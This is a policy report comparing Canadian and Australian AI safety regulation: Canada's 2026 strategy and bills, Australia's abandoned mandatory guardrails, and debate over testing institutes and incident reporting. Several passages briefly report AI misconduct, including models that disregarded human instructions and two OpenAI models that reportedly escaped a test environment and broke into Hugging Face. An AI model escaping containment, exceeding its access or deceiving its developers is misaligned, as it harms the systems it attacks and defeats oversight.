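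One of the strategy's own statistics casts doubt on the theory: 78% of firms that have not adopted AI say they do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The strategy calls this a "translation problem" and prescribes advice and practical examples, which may be right. But if most of these firms are holding back because they see no use for AI, stronger safety rules would have little effect on how many adopt it. The argument that safety measures justify themselves by increasing adoption would then be weaker for business than for the public.

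Sovereignty means reducing Canada's dependence on foreign companies, especially for computing power. The government plans a public supercomputer by 2031. It is finalising partnerships with data-centre builders, who have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030. It will support Canadian model developers such as Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. It has also formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany.

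Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, gives the total cost, in Canadian dollars. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that the measures are a mixture of new and already announced ones. These are the main items with a price attached:

| Item | C$ million | As a share of C$2.3 billion |
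|---|---|---|
| Affordable computing power for smaller companies | 700 | 30% |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, to invest in promising AI companies | 500 | 22% |
| Regional programmes to speed up adoption and commercialisation | 500 | 22% |
| A first AI "mission", to improve health care | 200 | 9% |
| Turning research at the national AI research institutes into companies | 130 | 6% |
| The Canadian institute (the AI safety institute) | 50 | 2% |
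| Support for artists and other creators who use AI | 50 | 2% |

The growth fund would let the federal government take shares in the most promising AI firms, and under the strategy the government also aims to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology. Owning part of a company and buying its products gives a government a financial reason to regulate it lightly. This conflict can be managed, as it is when governments own airlines or banks, but that usually requires a regulator with some independence from the minister who holds the shares.

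### What the strategy says about safety

Safety is the first of the strategy's six "pillars". The document calls for a "safety-first approach grounded in law" and acknowledges that AI systems will make consequential decisions about Canadians in hiring, lending, health care and public services, areas that AIDA also addressed. The strategy never mentions AIDA and proposes no general law in its place.

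The strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws, protection of elections against AI-generated misinformation, and work on watermarking AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it. A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme would help buyers identify trustworthy products. The C$50 million for the Canadian institute is meant to pay for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations" of models.

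The government says it will "proactively work with" the companies that build frontier models, and with other countries, to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. It does not say what happens if a company declines. The strategy does not require anyone to test a model before release or to report AI incidents, though it describes incident reporting as a useful signal for the public.

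This follows from treating trust as the goal. Consumers can see certification labels and watermarks, so these can plausibly increase trust and adoption, but few would notice a rule requiring developers to check whether their models can help someone attack a power grid. The strategy does give some weight to this less visible kind of safety. It promises to support research on "safe-by-design" AI and praises LawZero, the non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build systems that could oversee AI agents. But research is voluntary and puts no obligation on those who don't take part.

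### What critics found missing

Complaints about the strategy's vagueness came within hours. Riehl found few details on privacy protection or on how the government would regulate the sector, and Ha found little on how the plan would protect Canadians from AI's harmful effects. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts had called the 50-page document "very short on details".

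The government answered part of this criticism quickly. On the day of the launch, Carney said more information about the new laws would come within weeks. The government tabled Bill C-34, on social media and chatbots, six days later, and Bill C-36 five days after that. The passages on privacy and online harm were therefore thin mostly because of timing, as ministers seldom describe a bill before they table it. The criticism still holds for frontier models and high-impact systems, because no third bill followed to cover them.

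### The state of the bills in December 2026

Neither bill is law yet. C-34 was still awaiting second-reading debate on 23 October, when Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported calls from young people and others to strengthen it. By early December it had reached the Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. C-36 has moved more slowly. When MPs left for the summer, the official record of the bill, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), showed no debate since its introduction, and in November Solomon still described his privacy legislation as tabled.

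C-34 would impose a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Each service would have to write a digital safety plan, and a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would decide whether the plan was good enough. Social media companies would at first be banned from offering accounts to children under 16, but could get an exemption once the commission approved their plans. The commission may not be running when the ban takes effect, so the legal scholar Emily Laidlaw advised MPs to delay the ban.

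The bill includes rules on harmful chatbot output and users in crisis. In paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it "an important first step" and said its effect would depend on the details.

Under C-34, the Californian company from the previous section would probably need a safety plan for its chatbot. The published descriptions of the bill include no requirement that the company test its general-purpose system or bring in an outside assessor before release, as AIDA's amendments would have required. The bill revives the idea that AI companies should have to reduce foreseeable harm, but applies it to one kind of product.

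C-36 contains even less of AIDA. Gowling WLG notes that the bill has no standalone AI statute, although it does have provisions on automated decisions. Those provisions derive not from AIDA but from the privacy half of C-27, which would have given people a right to an explanation. They may not help the woman whose job application a retailer's software rejected. Canada's current federal privacy law covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, so C-36 would help her only if it widens that scope.

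C-36 has the same two penalty ceilings as AIDA. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives the maximum fine as C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and McLauchlan reports that the new regulator could itself impose up to C$10 million or 3%. At these rates, the "billions" Solomon mentioned are possible only for very large companies. A 3% penalty reaches C$2 billion once a company's global revenue passes about C$67 billion.

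C-36 has also revived the dispute over the regulator's independence. The bill would move enforcement against businesses from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer, to the new commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) objects that cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investors. OpenMedia is a campaign group opposing this part of the bill, and it states the objection as strongly as it can, but AIDA's critics raised much the same one.

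Timing is another weakness. Parliament Audit cites law professor Michael Geist's estimate that C-36 would not take effect until about 2030. That is about three years after AIDA's duties could have begun.

Both new bills could also die as AIDA did if the session ended before they passed, though a majority government has little reason to let that happen. A likelier problem is that disputes over other parts of C-34 will hold up its chatbot rules, as an argument about a privacy tribunal in the same bill held up AIDA in its last year. C-34 also contains the age ban, which MediaPolicy.ca considers vulnerable to a Charter of Rights challenge, and a definition of hate speech that the Conservatives are attacking. MediaPolicy.ca's account of the hearings is mostly about these two disputes and hardly mentions chatbots.

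### The G7 proposal

The government has put its effort on frontier models into diplomacy. In mid-September 2026, amid alarm over cases of AI systems disregarding human instructions, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body would make sense. Solomon raised AI safety with other G20 countries that month, and a few days later, on 22 September, he discussed the idea for the body with his G7 counterparts. The body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

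Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It watches for risks that cross borders and recommends common standards, but it can't compel anyone to adopt them. Its members carry out the recommendations through their own laws and regulators. This works fairly well for banks because every member already has a supervisor that can inspect a bank and order it to change.

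For frontier AI, Canada has no such supervisor. If a technology stability board found a model unsafe to release, the Canadian institute could publish the finding or pass it on, but no Canadian official would have a power written specifically to keep the model off the market. Such a board would therefore need each member country to have something like AIDA's duties for general-purpose AI. No minister has laid out a plan to reach an international agreement first and legislate afterwards, though the government could still be planning this, and it would be a sensible order for a country whose people mostly use American models.

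When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to the government's domestic legislation, including the chatbot rules. He also said Canada had a "very leading" role because it was investing C$150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). A later report attributes the C$150 million to Canada and Germany together. If most of that money is Canadian, the government is putting more into Bengio's attempt to build a safe system than the strategy gives Canada's own institute to evaluate other developers' systems.

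### Solomon on frontier AI in November

Solomon gave his fullest answer on the subject in Vancouver on 10 November 2026, the day Albanese announced safety duties for frontier developers in Australia. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, asked him whether there were enough safeguards. Solomon replied that plenty of AI is already regulated, and gave the example of medical devices, which need approval before sale. The example is true, but it does little to show that there are enough safeguards. AIDA's amendments left medical devices out because other law already covered them.

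He then conceded that the frontier was different and called what happens there "a real concern". He described the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what its makers intend, as the risk that a system "goes rogue and does something else". His domestic remedies were the privacy bill, with its rights to delete data, take down deepfakes and stop surveillance pricing (setting a customer's price from data about them), the planned digital regulator, and "another $50 million" for the Canadian institute, presumably the money in the June strategy. Only the institute has much to do with a model that goes rogue. He otherwise looked to international action, through the proposed stability board, and to research such as Bengio's, saying that "to solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI".

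### Where words and spending diverge

The budget, in which the Canadian institute gets about one dollar in every forty-six, is not a reliable guide to the government's priorities. Regulation costs the government very little because companies bear most of the expense of complying. AIDA would have cost far less than a supercomputer, so a government that was serious about binding rules could have had almost exactly the same budget.

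The budget is better evidence of the kind of safety the government prefers. It funds testing and research, which developers can welcome or ignore, and provides much more money to help AI companies grow. This is consistent with Solomon's promises in 2025, when he said openly that growth would come first.

His rhetoric changed more than the funding did. By autumn 2026 he was speaking of fines, rogue systems and a "regulator with teeth". That regulator would handle privacy and online harm, though a listener could easily take it as an answer to the fear of rogue systems. The bills to create it date from June, before the alarm of September. Under the published plans, it would have authority over a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and over a company that misuses personal data, but little or none over how a laboratory trains or tests its next model.

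The best explanation of the record is that ministers chose early on to regulate AI one harm at a time, starting with the harms voters notice, and later decided to seek an answer to frontier risk abroad. This approach seems to be starting to settle how Canada will handle everyday harms, though slowly if Geist is right about 2030. The government dropped the duties for frontier models that it had drafted in 2023 and has not replaced them with any domestic rule. Working through the G7 is defensible, because a Californian developer may well take more notice of seven governments than of one. But it also makes the result depend on the United States, a G7 member that was rejecting calls for stronger oversight at the United Nations in the same month that Solomon made his proposal.

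## Australia's official record: how mandatory guardrails were dropped in 2025

Australia's mandatory guardrails ended without an announcement, much as AIDA did. On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan whose safety chapter does not mention them. The reasons are easier to trace than Canada's because the Productivity Commission had published a case against the guardrails four months earlier, and officials have since had to release some internal papers.

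### A promise to consider

On 17 January 2024 the Australian government published its interim response to a public consultation on AI. The consultation had received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Respondents asked for further guardrails on high-risk uses and against unforeseen risks from frontier models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources concluded that current regulatory frameworks "do not fully address the risks of AI".

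Husic then made a cautious commitment as industry minister, saying in his release *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the government was "now considering" mandatory guardrails, through either changes to existing laws or new AI-specific laws. Officials used the same verb in a later brief to their minister, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) partly released under freedom of information law.

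Some lawyers read the government's position as a firmer commitment. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* told clients that the government would seek to regulate AI instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone, and that only the form of the law was still open. In 2025 the government abandoned its own finding that existing law fell short, but it did not break a promise to legislate, because it had never quite made one.

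A temporary expert group of twelve members, mostly academics, first met on 2 February 2024, with a mandate until 30 June. According to the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the group's terms of reference were to advise on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails". Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, said the members had the right skills to "steer the formation" of those guardrails. Because he was asking them what the guardrails should look like, not whether Australia needed any, the September 2024 proposal is not independent evidence that experts thought them necessary.

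### A new minister

Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost the industry portfolio on 12 May and Tim Ayres took it over. Fraser writes that the guardrails process "evaporated" with the change of minister.

The government took a little longer to drop the guardrails publicly. Less than a month into the job, Ayres told The Guardian that the government's response would include legislation and regulation, although it had not yet decided what kind. By August, the technology news site Startup Daily was reporting that Ayres and his department had begun work on lighter rules that relied largely on existing law. The minister's office also agreed that month to end a planned AI advisory body.

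The Productivity Commission published its interim report on 5 August, in the middle of this shift. The dates don't show whether the report changed ministers' minds or gave a good argument to ministers who had already changed them.

### The Productivity Commission's argument

Treasurer Jim Chalmers had ordered the inquiry in December 2024. He asked the commission for reforms that would raise productivity, so it approached AI as a question about growth.

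The interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) estimates that AI will add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over a decade. The estimate is rough because the studies behind it put the gain in multifactor productivity (growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain) at anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. The commission used a figure of "above 2.3%".

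It then argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before language models existed, and AI has made both much cheaper. If that is right, regulators should focus on how much AI adds to the risk of known harms. The last premise was that the prospect of rules can do damage, because companies delay investing until they see what a government will do. An industry association had described this "wait-and-see" effect in Australia.

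From these premises the Productivity Commission derived an order of work:

1. Each agency reviews the law in its own field. This "gap analysis" asks how people use AI there, how much risk it adds, and whether existing rules cover that risk.
2. If there is a gap, the government clarifies or amends those rules, or enforces them better.
3. If that is not enough, it passes a technology-neutral law. In 2024, for example, Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images were real or fake.
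4. Only when none of this works does the government consider rules specific to AI.

The guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use of AI, including those that existing or technology-neutral law could handle. The commission's best example was medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates them, had compared the ten guardrails with its own rules and found close parallels for every one, so manufacturers would have had to prove the same things twice. The commission also feared that the rules for general-purpose models would treat ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as high-risk.

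It therefore recommended that the government pause all steps towards mandating the guardrails until the reviews were finished. It also observed that few countries seemed likely to follow the European Union's AI Act, and cited Canada's stalled bill, AIDA, as one example.

### What changed in the final report

Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* gives the report's publication date as 19 December 2025, seventeen days after the National AI Plan. The government had therefore announced its choice before the commission published its final advice.

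The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) keeps much the same advice, with gap analyses first and AI-specific rules as a "last resort". It drops the separate recommendation to pause the guardrails, since the government had already moved away from them.

The commission also objected that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm. This is true of record-keeping but less convincing for testing, which can find a fault before anyone is hurt.

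The commission also gave more evidence that regulation deters investment, nearly all of it from the EU's data protection law. After that law took effect, technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering the market halved. The commission acknowledged that most of these studies cover only the short term. The law is also only loosely comparable to the guardrails, because it applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

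The commission later relaxed its position slightly. In August it would have allowed AI-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones were "not feasible". By December it would also allow them where technology-neutral rules could not adequately reduce the risk. The second test is easier to meet because a government can nearly always write a technology-neutral law, even if that law does little to reduce the risk.

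### Objections to waiting

The medical-device example shows that the guardrails needed an exemption like the one in AIDA, which is a less serious flaw than the commission suggested.

The commission wanted each agency to review the uses of AI in its own field, which is harder to do for general-purpose models because they belong to no single field. It said some harms might eventually need AI-specific law, but agencies using this method are more likely to find gaps in existing law after a model is released than before.

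The Gradient Institute (2025), a research organisation, made a related objection. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson Young, had served on the expert group. The institute accepted that the commission's approach could work for traditional technologies and some kinds of AI. But it argued that conventional principles of regulation do not account for advanced AI, which is general-purpose and whose capabilities develop unpredictably.

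The final report contains an example that helps the critics. Imported cars must meet Australian design rules before anyone can drive them on the road, because the government judged that general law would not protect people well enough from defects. The commission did not compare cars to frontier models, but someone arguing for pre-release testing could, since frontier models also come mostly from abroad and can have defects before the first customer uses them.

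Another weakness is that the commission set no deadline. It wanted reviews of most areas of civil and criminal law, and at one point in its interim report it proposed delaying economy-wide rules until the government had acted on all those reviews. By December 2025 it could name three completed AI reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The last of these found existing law "largely appropriate" but left many details for further review.

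HTI, the University of Technology Sydney institute that had supported the guardrails in 2024, proposed avoiding the delay by doing a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Productivity Commission replied that officials would then have designed the guardrails without knowing where the gaps were. That criticism is fair to the 2024 proposal but weaker as an answer to HTI, because officials could have used the results of a quick review to change the guardrails before a bill reached Parliament.

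Counting the Gradient Institute, the organisations that objected to the commission's approach, HTI among them, had ties to six of the expert group's twelve members. These organisations do not necessarily speak for those six people, but the government was moving away from much of the advice available from the specialists it had chosen.

### From ten voluntary guardrails to six practices

Nine of the ten guardrails in the 2024 voluntary standard matched the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth asked companies to consult the people their systems affected, whereas the mandatory version required a conformity assessment. A business that adopted the standard was preparing for duties it could expect to face later.

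In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses use AI, replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption. They cover accountability, planning for impacts, managing risk, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and human control. Much of the advice is the same, and small business owners are more likely to read six points than ten. But companies no longer had a matching set of mandatory rules to prepare for. White & Case describes the guidance as part of a series of voluntary instruments that began with a set of ethics principles in 2019.

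The commission liked the guardrails as voluntary advice and noted that many large companies already did something similar. This slightly weakens its point about cost. If large companies were already testing their systems and planning for risks, a legal duty to do so would have cost them less, although they would still have had to pay for formal proof of compliance.

### The institute first, then the plan

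The government announced its AI safety institute on 25 November and published the plan a week later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had set out both dates in a submission to the minister, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), which a senior official cleared on 24 November. The department wrote that the plan would announce the government's position on regulating AI, with the institute as "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach".

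In February 2026 the same division told the assistant minister that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers". The two descriptions are compatible only if an advisory body can be a main part of a regulatory approach. The institute was also not ready in November. Officials did not expect it to start testing frontier models in-house until April.

The submission points to an ordinary reason for the first date, which fell in AI Week, on the day of an industry event at the National Press Club. But because the institute was announced first, people welcomed it before they had seen the plan. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, another former member of the expert group, responded with "Bravo!", according to Information Age. Press reports had already suggested that a dedicated AI act would not go ahead, but the government had not yet published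 its position. Praise from that week is therefore poor evidence of support for dropping the guardrails.

Papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that the plan was still changing on 27 November, when an adviser in Ayres's office emailed a draft and said edits were still to come from the offices of the prime minister and Amanda Rishworth, the workplace relations minister. The main regulatory choice was probably settled by then, since officials had described the institute's place in it three days earlier.

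### What the plan says

In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Agencies and regulators "will retain responsibility" for identifying, assessing and addressing harms in their own fields, and the institute is to advise them.

The chapter does not state that the mandatory guardrails were withdrawn or postponed, or mention that the government had proposed these ten legal duties fifteen months earlier. Journalists made the decision explicit. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025), for example, reported that Labor had rejected the stand-alone legislation Husic wanted.

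Under the plan, the government would still consider new restrictions on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. It would rely on its general crisis framework to handle a major AI incident. The plan left the labelling of AI-generated content, which guardrail 6 would have made compulsory, to voluntary guidance. Startup Daily's *The Australian government releases DIY National AI Plan* made this voluntary approach its headline complaint.

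In January 2024 the government found that existing frameworks did not fully address AI's risks, but by December 2025 it was calling them strong. It had some grounds for more confidence, since Parliament had passed the law on sexual images and the completed reviews had mostly recommended small changes. But those reviews dealt with health care, medical devices and consumer law, and did not settle what a developer should do before releasing a frontier model. The Greens senator David Shoebridge called the government's position "glib assurances", as quoted in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. The government did promise in the plan to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

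### The advisory body that never met

Husic had also announced a permanent AI advisory body, to follow the temporary expert group. The 2024–25 budget provided A$21.6 million for this body and a reshaped National AI Centre.

According to documents released under a Senate order and reported by Information Age, the department received 275 applications and had twelve nominees by February 2025. The nominees then heard nothing for six months. In August, Ayres's office approved telling them that the body would not go ahead. Officials would not notify the unsuccessful applicants, but would handle their enquiries case by case. The selection process had cost A$188,337.

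Public confirmation came in December, in answers to questions from the Senate, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). Fraser says the body ended in February 2026, but the decision was about six months old by then.

A government spokesperson said that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the proposal, meaning mainly the new institute. This argument has some merit, because full-time technical staff can test models in a way that a panel of part-time advisers can't. But the advisory body was supposed to bring in independent views from industry, academia and civil society, and the institute is a branch of the department. The institute may also have been a later justification, since the talking points prepared in August, as quoted by Information Age, said only that it was prudent to consider how best to get expert advice.

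The decision also removed a channel for business. Hawke (2025), writing for the opposition in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI*, complained that it had left companies "voiceless" while Ayres wanted unions at the "top table".

### Husic, the academics and the unions

Husic kept calling for an AI act from the backbench. In June 2025 he worried that Australia would continue to go without "something that is solid and uniform". Ayres answered in general terms that the government would develop "an Australian approach" suited to the country's interests and capabilities. That did not address Husic's concern about uniformity, since a company's duties under existing laws depend on its sector. The commission had a better argument against a single set of rules, which it thought would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others because the right remedy would differ from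 one harm to the next.

The academics complained more about pace. Nicholas Davis of HTI welcomed the plan's direction but wanted urgent action, above all on privacy. He pointed out that people may not know their data has been collected by a company, "let alone used to deny you a service or charge you more". Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, saw no real investment or urgency in the plan. The government said it was monitoring the technology and would respond to problems as they arose, and it had pledged A$29.9 million for the national AI safety institute. The safety chapter said the attorney-general was leading privacy reform but gave no date.

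Unions had opposed the commission's approach in August and September. The MEAA's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), from the media and arts union, disputed the assumption that higher productivity would lead to higher wages for workers. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) argued that employers' existing duty to consult staff about major workplace changes was too weak for AI. The commission noted that awards and enterprise agreements already required consultation and that employers thought this was enough.

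Yet the ACTU welcomed the institute, and ACTU assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell expected it to help hold technology companies to account. The government had said the institute would help "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but it could do that only by advising regulators, so Mitchell may have expected too much.

The government had also given unions a more solid reason for goodwill by ruling out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission. The chair of the Tech Council of Australia had said copyright law was one of the things holding the country back. Ministers sided with media workers on that issue, so the plan did not simply follow the technology industry's requests.

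## Expert argument: can testing protect people without legislation behind it?

Hardly anyone argues that testing is enough by itself. Ministers in both countries have defended combining testing with general law, while their critics want it combined with law written for AI. They disagree mainly about what should happen when an institute finds a fault, or when a company refuses to let it test.

### Existing law, with expert advice

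Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, put the government's case in July 2026, a few days before Albanese promised mandatory standards. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports him saying that every relevant agency and regulator would work on AI safety using "laws that already exist", with new powers and tougher enforcement where necessary. The Productivity Commission had taken much the same view a year earlier.

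Chaney, an independent MP, called this "hands-off" and too slow, though she did not necessarily want a single AI act. Walsh, the University of New South Wales scientist who had welcomed the institute, said existing laws would not be enough, but he cared less about whether the new ones came in one act or several. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, considered the institute a critical step but also wanted a digital duty of care.

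The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* objects more specifically, based on British experience, that relying on existing regulators is adaptable and takes account of context, but many of them lack resources, powers and technical expertise. A testing institute can supply only the expertise. That may be enough for a discriminatory hiring tool, where a regulator has legal authority but may not know how the software works. But no regulator in Canada or Australia is responsible for checking general-purpose models before release, so expertise alone is not enough for them.

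### Evidence first, rules later

Britain founded its institute partly on the idea that governments should understand AI before regulating it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could make effective policy only if they understood the technology.

Europe's experience gives some support to this caution. EU legislators had to rush to fit generative models into a law they had designed for other kinds of AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They have since postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

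*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It proposes laws that produce evidence, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices and report certain incidents.

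The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 on similar grounds. The free-market think tank prefers rules based on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks, and it expects the law's reports to give policymakers the information they need to refine it. So even a sceptic of regulation can accept a reporting law. Wanting evidence first is a better reason to oppose detailed technical rules than to oppose making companies disclose what has gone wrong.

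SB 53's first big test went badly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Californian officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets that threshold high. A developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than US$1 billion in property damage. The other main trigger is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises such a risk.

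Opponents of early legislation can fairly point out that the law missed an important event before it was a year old. But the fault was in the threshold, which legislators could have set lower. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend yearly updates to its main definitions, beginning by January 2027. Those definitions cover who counts as a frontier developer but not what counts as an incident.

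### How much hold does a mid-sized country have?

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, acknowledges that most of the most advanced models are developed by firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Canada and Australia have the same problem, and their markets are smaller. Either country could fine a foreign company or threaten to exclude its product, but the company might choose to leave, and local users would lose the model. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, adds that if every government writes its own testing standards, developers will face the cost of overlapping and inconsistent regimes.

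The British committee, a cross-party group of MPs, still recommended legislation. The EU regulates foreign developers by setting conditions for access to its market, and a smaller country can do the same, though with less leverage. It can also limit the extra cost by accepting test results that a developer has already prepared for the EU.

A small market is also a reason to doubt voluntary testing. If a company cares too little about Australian customers to obey an Australian law, it may not care enough to give Australian testers access to its unreleased model. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in the Australian public policy journal Pearls and Irritations, answers that testers can earn access by being useful. It attributes Britain's early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to the British institute's much larger funding. Australia had no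 such opportunity. The article also argues that a government without its own experts is more likely to regulate too harshly out of caution.

### What voluntary access has given Britain

The British institute is the best available test of the voluntary approach. Like the Canadian and Australian institutes, it has no statutory power to demand access to a model, but it is older, is better funded and has closer relations with the leading developers. If its access is fragile, the other two institutes are unlikely to have secure access.

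The UK AI Security Institute's record is good in many ways. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. According to an article in Lawfare, developers often understand what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against misuse. A government that tests a model before launch can use that time to prepare.

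The count of vulnerabilities does not show how many the developers fixed before release or how serious the rest were. A developer can also launch on schedule without acting on the testers' findings. The British committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor any action when the government and the company disagree about safety.

In September 2026 Britain also learned that a developer's willingness to share its models may not be enough. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House had asked the frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. CSIS describes a stricter measure from June, a US export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

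A British statute guaranteeing access might not have helped in this episode, though the episode is often treated as an argument for one. A company facing both a White House request and a British legal demand would probably have put the White House first. However, a statute could have forbidden the company to launch the model in Britain until the institute had tested it. The company would then have had a commercial reason to press Washington to end the delay early. That reason would be weaker in a country with fewer customers, so the small-market argument is strong on this point.

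Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on privileged access, help build a British industry of independent testers, and do more research on subjects such as verification. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the British government has planned changes to legislation and a new incident response, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Three years after Britain opened its institute to learn how to regulate frontier AI, it still has no legislative framework for doing so. A government can always find a reason to gather more evidence, and the voluntary model sets no point at which it must stop.

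### Incidents that nobody has to report

A test before release shows how a model behaves in the laboratory. After release, the government usually depends on the developer to report what happens, and the developer has reasons to keep quiet. The British committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, judged that the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories had the weakest institutional design of any arrangement it examined. One of its examples is Anthropic, which revised its own safety policy without consulting governments or the people affected. Outside observers called the revision a significant weakening.

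The usual reply is that companies disclose incidents because customers and journalists would punish them for hiding one, and OpenAI did announce the Hugging Face break-in itself. But a company chooses when to publish, and a blog post is a poor way to warn a foreign government whose systems may be at risk. Australia, for example, received late notice of the Medicare breach.

A reporting law may also work poorly without an authority that can enforce it, although the evidence here is a single case. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. The Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models for almost a year, but the EU could not yet enforce them.

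### Institutes that ministers can redirect

A minister can abolish an institute by announcement if that is how it was created. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned of this risk in the United States, where a decision within one department could change or abolish the institute. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* therefore urged Congress to authorise such an agency permanently. In Australia, ministers cancelled the AI advisory body, which no act protected, before it had met.

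The best reply also comes from the American case, where testing continued after the centre's name and political emphasis changed. According to CSIS, by mid-2026 the centre had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it wider access than before. A statute would not guarantee money or staff. AIDA, for example, would have allowed a minister to leave the commissioner's post empty. The main advantage of a statute is that ministers who wanted to close the institute would have to ask parliament publicly and give reasons.

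### Do European and Californian laws protect Canadians and Australians anyway?

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If the EU forces the developer to make that model safer, Canadians and Australians may benefit without any law of their own. The two foreign laws most likely to have this effect work quite differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
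| Developers covered | Those that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above US$500 million in annual revenue |
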